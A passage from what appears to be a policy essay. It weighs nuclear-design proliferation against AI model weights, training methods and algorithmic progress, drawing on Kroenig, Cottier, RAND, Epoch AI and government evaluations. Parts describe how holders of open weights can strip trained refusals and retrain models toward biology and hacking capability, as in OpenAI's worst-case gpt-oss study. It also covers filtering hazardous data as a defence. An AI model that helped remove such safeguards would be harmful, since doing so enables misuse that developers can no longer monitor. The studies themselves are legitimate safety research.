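Real programmes are more complicated, since knowing the design early can also show a country which material to produce. But the arithmetic explains why the historical record gives such poor estimates of a design's value. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, almost every national programme had to produce its own material as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. A developer that obtains a rival's training methods while it waits for chips is in much the same position as a country that obtains a weapon design while it is still producing the material.

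Recipients also need less know-how if they will accept a cruder weapon, though physicists disagreed about how much less. The Livermore physicists were designing for a state that wanted a reliable military weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make something much cruder using public knowledge. Teller dismissed the idea. Taylor later signed a more cautious assessment that this was still possible, but that the group would need people with expertise in several quite different fields.

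### Buying a design, and buying the equipment

Pakistan is the best-known case of a country that reportedly received a proven design from a willing supplier. American officials said China handed over detailed plans of a bomb it had already tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress that Pakistan still needed several years to master the technology, and they quote an official who compared the design to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a cake at the first attempt.

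In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig uses the same case to make nearly the opposite point, noting that Pakistan would probably have had great difficulty producing such a design without China. Both points can be true, because a design that takes years to use may still save many more years of work. China also supplied uranium-enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Because Pakistan had this help, which is close to the top of Bucy's chart, it is impossible to say how much of its progress came from the drawings.

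Iraq tried to do without that sort of teaching. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a thorough literature search, good computers and specialised equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it still had no weapon, and experts disagreed about how close it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly blame a shortage of skilled people. They treat Iraq as a test of whether modern "black box" equipment, which a user can operate without understanding how it works, removes the need for tacit know-how, and they conclude that it reduces the need but doesn't eliminate it.

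Iraq's experience is only suggestive, because lack of know-how was not its only problem. Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981, which closed off one route to fissile material, and foreign governments intercepted some of its purchases. The boundary between know-how and equipment also shifts, because once an engineer has built a skill into a machine or a computer program, the next recipient can buy it. The advice to protect people rather than documents can therefore go out of date.

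### What the statistics can separate

Case studies can be chosen to suit an argument, so Kroenig examined 156 countries between 1945 and 2000 to see whether those that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted assistance as sensitive if a capable state helped a country design or build a weapon, supplied a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped build plants that could produce such material. He did not count ordinary research reactors, power stations or scientific exchanges.

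He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, a standard method for studying how long it takes for something to happen. It estimates a country's chance of acquiring weapons in a given year if it has not done so already, and how much each characteristic multiplies that chance:

> h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance, each x is a characteristic such as having received assistance, and each β measures the effect of that characteristic. In a model that also included wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, β for assistance was 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, assistance was associated with roughly eight times the yearly chance of acquiring a weapon. Among the 18 countries that Kroenig counted as actively pursuing one, it was associated with about 4.4 times the chance.

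Suppliers do not choose recipients at random. A country that gets help may be richer, more threatened or more determined than one that doesn't. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching observations of countries that had received assistance with similar ones that had not. The estimated effect rose to about 13 times. He also removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time, and the finding held.

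Those checks are useful, but matching can only account for characteristics that a researcher can measure. France may have helped Israel because it could see that Israel was serious about acquiring nuclear weapons, and the data don't measure that. There are also very few cases. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received assistance as Kroenig defined it.

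The variable is also crude, because it records only whether a country received assistance, not how much. Kroenig's discussion of individual cases presents Egypt as a country that never got the bomb partly because suppliers kept turning it down, yet his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help from 1980. Iraq and Taiwan are also on the list, though he says they received little assistance. Israel, by contrast, got a reactor, a reprocessing plant, a weapon design, training in France and permission to observe French tests.

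The study gives fairly good evidence that large packages of help matter, but it cannot separate the effect of the drawings from that of the machinery or the teachers, because they usually arrived together. This is its most serious limitation for ranking artefacts. It also counts only assistance from states, so it leaves out the most famous transfer, Fuchs's documents.

The recipient's own industry had an even larger estimated effect. Countries above a threshold of steel production and electricity capacity were about 31 times as likely to acquire weapons in a given year as otherwise similar countries below it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* helps explain why. Drawings don't supply the things on his deliberately incomplete list of what a country needs, which includes physicists, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money,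 and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

Even civilian nuclear help may provide some of what a weapons programme needs. *Spreading Temptation*, a study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. But *Supply to Deny* argues that such research overlooks how nuclear supply has also supported efforts to stop the bomb from spreading. A supplier that stops supplying may lose any influence the relationship gave it.

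Scholars disagreed about the role of know-how before Kroenig ran his models. He cites Alexander Montgomery, who argued in 2005 that recipients without long experience of a weapons programme would struggle whatever they had been given. Each side can cite the customers of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who helped spread his country's nuclear technology abroad. Between 1987 and 2002, Iran, Libya and North Korea received enrichment technology from Pakistan, and Libya also got a weapon design. Libya had the most complete package of the three, according to Kroenig's list, but gave up its programme without building a bomb. North Korea tested one in 2006. Iran made steady progress, and American intelligence analysts judged in 2007 that it might be able to produce a weapon as early as 2009, but it had not done so by the end of that year.

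## What does a recipient gain from model weights?

Pakistan reportedly received a proven bomb design and still needed several years to make use of it. Someone who receives a trained model's weights has much less left to do, because the most expensive step, training, is over. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates what remains. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. They repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that the copy worked properly, and completed a full evaluation within about a month of the release. For a skilled team with good hardware, T(with) can be weeks.

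### Running, changing and keeping the model

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware but no further research. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold in memory, so the recipient has to spread the model over many chips.

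Renting that hardware can be cheap if the holder has only a few jobs to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested several models on a simulated attack on a company network in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At developers' advertised prices, an attempt of that length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, and about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic.

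Smaller models need much less hardware. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the world's best models within a year. A hobbyist whose computer can't run today's leading model may therefore only have to wait for a smaller one that is equally good.

The recipient can also fine-tune the model. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training. If so, further training can improve existing weights a lot. But Z.ai had its own data, tools and experienced staff, and an outsider with only the weights would probably achieve less.

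When customers use a model through an API, the developer can monitor for misuse, ban users, fix flaws in its safeguards, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. A model trained to refuse harmful requests retains that training in its weights, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it. CAISI therefore treats its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

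Someone with the weights can run a model for as long as they have the hardware, whereas API customers lose access when the developer retires it. AISI lists this dependability as a benefit of open models, along with privacy and the freedom to adapt them. But because recipients keep their copies, nobody can undo a mistaken release.

A weights file is useless without software that matches the model's architecture. Developers of open-weight models usually make sure this software is available, but a thief who took only the weights might struggle to use them. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a short forum exchange, one participant guessed that recreating the missing parts could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the model was. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate. The participants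 thought the situation unlikely, because anyone able to take the weights could probably take some of the code too.

### What the file leaves out

According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone use the weights, even commercially, but Z.ai has not disclosed the training data or the methods specific to the model. A company could build a business on GLM-5.2 without knowing how to train its successor.

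Stolen weights have the same limitation. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written essay, that the weights reveal the architecture but not much else. A possible exception is a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could get some of the company's secrets by asking the model for them. One commenter doubted that current frontier models were trained on such material.

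Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to illustrate why insights are more useful than weights for developing new models. Anyone who had learned of the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every large language model they trained afterwards. Someone with only a weights file has one model, which falls further behind with each new generation.

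The file can still become more useful over time. The same researchers note that fine-tuning, better prompting and scaffolding are cheap enough for small teams, or even individuals, to apply to public models. If somebody finds a better way to use a model two years after its release, everyone who kept the weights can benefit.

### A product that anyone can copy

The Defense Science Board gave plain product sales a low rank. That rank still makes sense for weights if the recipient wants to make the next model, but it is a poor guide if the recipient only wants to use the model.

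An open-weight release is closer to the products the task force most wanted to control, which came with sophisticated operating information, than to a machine sold without operating data. In 1976 the buyer of such a machine had to work out how to keep it running. Weights don't wear out, open releases normally come with instructions, and the holder can retrain the model for a new purpose.

Because weights are easy to copy, they can also reach many recipients. If a set of weights saves one group a year of work, releasing it publicly could save a year for every group that wanted the capability and couldn't build it. A ranking by time saved per recipient doesn't account for the number of recipients. Copying the file takes almost no resources, but each running copy needs chips, so a recipient with one server can do far less with the same file than a recipient with ten thousand.

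### OpenAI's worst-case test

How much a release adds depends on what people could already download. OpenAI tried to estimate what its open-weight model gpt-oss would add before releasing it in August 2025, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests. But the OpenAI team argued that a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so they retrained it themselves.

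OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Using the company's own training tools, they removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 in both fields, and in biology also with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

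In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, though its lead was often small or within statistical noise. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. It still performed worse than o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security knowledge. For example, the model managed its time badly or gave up too soon on a promising approach. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High in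 either field, and OpenAI released the model.

The biology comparison was uneven because the team retrained only gpt-oss. The other open models might also have improved with retraining, in which case gpt-oss added even less than it seemed to. Other limitations make the study look too reassuring. The training sets were small and the software around the model was simple, so a real attacker might do better. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in a real attack, so a lead of a few points can't be converted into weeks or months saved. OpenAI was also assessing a product it hoped to release.

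Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose ten releases in a row each score two points above the best open model of the day. Each adds little, but together they raise the best open model's score by 20 points, which may be enough to make the last model dangerous. The researchers therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute capability as well.

The hacking result is now out of date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on one simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

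### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Developers can try to make weights less helpful to dangerous recipients by removing hazardous material from the training data. OpenAI filtered harmful biosecurity content out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. The two performed about equally well on biology tests. This suggests the halving had little effect, though other differences between the models may have hidden a larger one.

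In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment. They trained several models from scratch with the same architecture and the same amount of text, but filtered documents related to dangerous biology out of some of the training sets. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents from the main training phase and 9% from a short final phase. The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, with no measurable loss in their other abilities. Their filtering was far more thorough than halving a few datasets, which may be why it worked better.

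The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. A plausible reason is that later safeguards mostly suppress knowledge a model still has, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

Still, each model was originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times the 300 million used in the experiment, so a recipient with enough money and text could train well beyond what the experiment tested.

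An easier way around the filter is to supply the hazardous information along with the question, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use information supplied this way, and that none of the safeguards they tested withstood retraining combined with search. Their models were small by current standards, at 6.9 billion weights. A frontier model can reason much better about a document it has just been shown, so filtering might hold it back less.

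Filtering therefore lengthens T(with), because the recipient has to find the missing material elsewhere, which is probably harder for a novice than for an expert. Filtering may do less to slow hacking, because a developer can't remove ordinary programming from a coding model's training data. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai promotes GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent" cyber capabilities.

### How soon the advantage expires

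A recipient who can't get the weights of a leading closed model can wait for an open model that performs as well. For someone who only wants to use the model, that wait is roughly the most time a stolen copy could save.

Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months. The US government's CAISI estimated in the spring of 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

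| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
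| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The British figure is a range because GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on simulated networks it matched only a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch's October figure comes from a different set of tests, so I wouldn't take it as evidence that the gap in hacking has stopped narrowing.

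How far one model appears to trail another depends heavily on the test. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private set that CAISI created, it scored 42% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can train on public problems or similar material, which can make their models look better than they are. The public set may also be too easy to separate strong models, so training on it may not explain all of the difference between the two results.

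Developers' own figures can be even more flattering. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored higher than leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.ai announced the model at first only for selected security partners, and Epoch AI later placed it six to seven months behind.

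All of these estimates measure past lags. On a personal web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind a closed model with the same score, but cautions that the best closed models were further ahead in capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI says its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. A recipient waiting for an open equivalent of the newest closed model could wait longer than any lag in the table.

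Model weights also remain useful after they stop giving the recipient an advantage over other people. A model that is months behind can still do everything it could do at release, and defenders may not have caught up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

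### Stealing a model that speeds up research

Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would be worth much on the market while open models are only a couple of months behind. A thief would also struggle to match the original developer's prices because they would lack the chips and economies of scale.

The essay makes an exception for unreleased models. Published lags are measured from a model's release, so they leave out the time the developer spends using it internally. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and an open equivalent appears six months after its release, a thief who takes the weights at the start of those three months saves nine months rather than six.

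The gain could be much larger if the model speeds up AI research itself. In Banerjee's hypothetical case, a future OpenAI model makes research five times as fast, and a country that is behind steals it to accelerate its own programme. How far ahead this would put the country depends on how much of its research the model can speed up. If *f* is that share of the work and *m* is the speed-up, then:

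> months of ordinary progress = months with the model ÷ (1 − f + f/m)

Suppose the country has the model for six months before it could have obtained an equivalent. If the model speeds up all of the country's research fivefold, the country does 30 months of work in that time and gains 24 months. If half of the research time is normally spent on experiments that the model can't speed up, the country does 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 months of work and gains only four. A country short of chips might do worse still, because the stolen model would compete with its experiments for the same hardware. A recipient with no research programme would gain nothing from the speed-up.

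For a recipient with a strong programme, such a model would remove much of the distinction between weights and methods, because the weights would also help it produce successors. The five-fold speed-up is only an illustration, and OpenAI's worst-case study doesn't provide a measurement to replace it. Wallace and colleagues didn't test for self-improvement because they considered gpt-oss far from High capability in that area. They made that judgement in August 2025 about a model meant for public release, so it is weak evidence about the models developers have since built and kept private.

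## How much do methods, code and experienced staff shorten the building of a model?

A recipient that wants to make its own models has to find methods that work, write the training software, prepare the data and hire people who can keep a training run going. In the best-documented case, GPT-3, OpenAI published the papers but kept the weights, so anyone who wanted full control of a similar model had to build one. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of studies that Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities in 2022, traces who did so and what helped them. It draws on public sources and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

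### The spread of GPT-3-like models

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Cottier found that the London laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, in May 2022. Even 23 months is a low estimate, because users complained that OPT was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication.

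Neither interval measures how long the work took. Meta's team had a trained model about 11 weeks after starting, including 33 days for the final training run. Well over a year of the 23 months had passed before the project began.

The cost fell sharply between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Cottier estimated that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million) and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the estimates were roughly $49 million and $6 million. The main reason was better hardware, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. OpenAI could not have prevented that saving by keeping its papers private.

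A published method could have cut the cost further. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. This finding is usually called "Chinchilla", after the model that demonstrated it. Cottier estimated that a developer who applied it could build an equivalent of GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

He judged that compute had been the biggest barrier for would-be builders, followed by people with the right experience. A typical project spent perhaps 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, although salaries don't fully reflect how hard it was to find those people. He didn't think data or algorithmic insights had held anyone up much, because data was cheap by comparison and developers had published most of the insights. If OpenAI and its rivals had kept their methods secret, insights might have been a much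 bigger barrier.

Cottier thinks publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped builders up most. Interest surged more after people with access to the model posted examples of its work online than when the paper came out. Sponsored compute came second. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing to EleutherAI, an independent research collective, and French research agencies provided €3 million worth for the BLOOM model. Open-source training tools came third. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM contributed to OPT-175B, BLOOM and several other models. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high school student could do it with this code and enough money.

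DeepMind and Google needed much less help. According to Cottier, they already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the knowledge that such models were so useful and would predictably improve with size. He guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have found either the scaling laws or a model as capable as GPT-3 in about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Six months is thus his rough estimate of the time the papers saved the strongest rivals. GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than past trends in training compute implied, and one researcher thought it had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. Both figures are higher than Cottier's estimate but well within his interval.

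### Code, settings and data

Cottier also estimated what smaller artefacts were worth to particular recipients, which few other researchers have tried.

| Artefact | Recipient | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published training settings | EleutherAI | 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
| Training code for a model like GPT-3 | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code for a model like GPT-3 | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
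| A large enough dataset, and code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

EleutherAI actually copied its settings from the GPT-3 paper, because it could not afford to search for good ones. The other rows estimate how much sooner each group would have finished if somebody had already published what it needed. All the figures are educated guesses, and elsewhere in the series Cottier puts the first at two weeks instead of a month.

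The same code saved EleutherAI about four times as much time as it saved Meta, which had more engineers. Part of the difference arose because most EleutherAI contributors worked far less than full-time. Cottier expected the leading developers to gain even less because they had private software. He was 90% confident that releasing code a year or more after a model would speed up their next models by no more than a month.

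Weights also gave builders little help in this case. Open models comparable to GPT-3 arrived about two years after it, when the leading developers had already moved on. Cottier thought that most builders would have lacked compute and talent even if the release had come earlier.

Cottier advised developers to be most careful about publishing algorithmic insights, followed by training data, models, software tools and training code. This order doesn't follow from the table, where missing code delayed EleutherAI more than missing data did. He described his confidence in his policy conclusions as low to medium.

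He called one pattern in these cases a "diffusion cascade". When a developer keeps a model private, other people release datasets, smaller models, software and details of their methods, which together make it easier to build a similar model. For example, Meta trained OPT-175B using part of The Pile, a dataset EleutherAI had published, and NVIDIA software that was heavily influenced by GPT-2. Each release lowers T(without) for the next builder, so any other artefact can save that builder less time.

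EleutherAI never produced an equivalent of GPT-3. Its largest model in this period, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed significantly worse. Cottier counted this as an unsuccessful replication, but one objection is that the group chose to stop and could have gone further. He partly conceded the point about ability, writing in December 2022 that groups like EleutherAI now seemed capable of replicating GPT-3 if they could collect enough data. If the group lost interest in matching GPT-3, its record is poor evidence of how hard that was to do.

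### What makes an insight valuable to someone else

Developers have become more secretive since GPT-3, so the value of an unpublished insight matters more than it did in 2020. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND list six properties that vary between insights.

| Property | What it describes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much there is to convey | A short idea is easier to remember and pass on |
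| Access | How many staff need it for their work | More people could leak it |
| Medium and location | Whether it is in code, documents or memory | It affects how the insight could leave the company |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | Rivals may learn it without any leak |
| Transferability | How well it works on other models and hardware | More recipients can use it |
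| Shelf life | How soon others find it, or something better | It limits how long the advantage lasts |

The first four affect how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two affect its value to a rival. The RAND team saw no strong link between the two groups. The transformer, for example, is compact but very valuable. The 20 experts the team consulted considered leaks through people highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries.

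Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the threat from insights varies more than the threat from weights, because a recipient needs compute, data and engineers to apply an insight.

This is one reason they don't rank particular insights by importance. Ranking them would also require judging how harmful an insight could be, how likely others are to discover it independently, and how the wider competition is going. They leave those judgements to developers.

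### Reasoning models

The RAND team gives the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, as one example of an easily observed insight. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024 and kept the details of its training private, but rivals could still see that it worked. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a paper on its own reasoning model, R1. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months, using less training compute.

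The two announcements were four months apart, compared with seven months for GPT-3 and Gopher. But DeepSeek could have been working on reasoning before o1 appeared, so the gap doesn't measure how long it took to respond.

As with DeepMind in 2020, OpenAI's demonstration reached a large developer, DeepSeek, that already had chips and skilled staff. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They credit part of its success to algorithmic innovations, including training on the outputs of reasoning models.

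DeepSeek's paper showed other developers that reasoning models were possible and explained how the company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve its model's reasoning. Developers can apply this kind of method to an existing base model without repeating pre-training, so it is useful to many groups that could not have used the GPT-3 papers to build a model from scratch.

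By 2026 Epoch AI was describing reasoning training as "all the rage" among frontier models. It is hard to say how much of this spread was due to the recipe, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked and DeepSeek released R1's weights along with the paper. A developer could follow the recipe, start from the weights or do both. The same complications make it hard to tell what Pakistan gained from a weapon design alone.

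### How fast methods improve

Another way to judge the value of methods is to measure how much compute they save. The estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. As a formula:

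> compute needed after t months = compute needed now × 2^(−t/8)

After a year, a developer would need about 35% of the original compute, an almost threefold improvement in efficiency. The 95% interval for the halving time is around 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one measure of ability and finds a sixfold yearly improvement, or about ninefold among models with the best algorithms of their day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, is closer to a recipient's situation because it measures how much less compute later developers needed to match an ability that somebody had already reached. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)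 cites a lower estimate based on the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of better hardware.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | General ability | 6 times, or 9 (range 3 to 40) among models with the best algorithms |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing ability, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
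| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open-weight models | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Epoch AI | All training, one author's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) |

The figures differ partly because MIRI's analysis includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. MIRI's headline figure of 60 times also depends on subjective weights for each level of ability, and the median is 16.

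All of the estimates rest on thin data. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. The Epoch AI article, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, describes a serious criticism of that estimate. The calculation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, true growth could be as much as nine times slower. The article still concludes that efficiency probably improves several times over each year, because quite different methods support that conclusion.

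These rates show how quickly T(without) falls for a recipient that simply waits, not how much it would gain from one company's secrets.

### Why large developers may gain more

The gains are also more uneven than the estimates show. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Combining all the changes, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped. The combined gain is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' figures imply for 2012 to 2023.

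Gundlach's team looked for the rest in improvements that become more valuable as models get larger. To express this, they wrote the gain from a better method as a function of compute:

> compute needed with the new method = C ÷ f(C)

Here C is the compute the old method needs, and f(C) is the factor by which the new method reduces it. If f(C) is always 2, the new method halves the compute every developer needs, but if f(C) rises with C, big developers save a larger share. The transformer seems to be the second kind of improvement. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly undemanding level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

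Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the scale of 2023 models and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla finding a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the usual way to divide up gains that multiply.

If this is right, a small group gains much less from the most famous insights in AI than a company with a large data centre does. A thief with little hardware who stole the transformer design before it was published in 2017 might still have built only modest models.

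The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million weights and, as Epoch AI notes, the researchers had to project their results across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out gains from post-training and better data. Epoch's author suspects that data accounts for much of the progress people attribute to algorithms, since developers have moved from raw web text to carefully selected and often artificial examples. If so, a recipient that obtained a company's architecture but not its ways of preparing data might miss a large part of the benefit.

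### What a developer's secrets are worth

To find out whether individual companies have useful secrets, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used to train it. Their statistical model has four parts:

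> log-odds of a correct answer = compute + period of release + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term captures any advantage a company shows consistently across its models, and the remainder covers everything specific to one model.

Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models. Over the period, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold. A recipient trying to overtake the leaders would therefore gain little from their secrets without comparable hardware.

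By contrast, methods can replace a lot of compute for a developer who wants to reach a level that others have already passed. Among the major companies, the compute needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to that fall.

This appears to conflict with Gundlach's finding that new methods do little for small models, but the two findings can both be true if small models owe most of their gains to data and post-training. Gundlach's team mostly tested architecture and training techniques, whereas Mertens and colleagues counted anything that improved a company's results, including better datasets, fine-tuning and help from stronger models.

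The broad definition also makes the company figures hard to interpret. Microsoft came out about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. This gap is unlikely to reflect their technical skill. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which were trained on artificial data. Such data could raise a test score a great deal for little compute, so the "secret" may be a dataset more than a method.

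Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After accounting for the developer and the date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Some of this spread arises because companies design models for purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test. But the spread still suggests that a recipient could obtain a company's general methods and build a much worse model than the company's best.

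### What experienced staff bring

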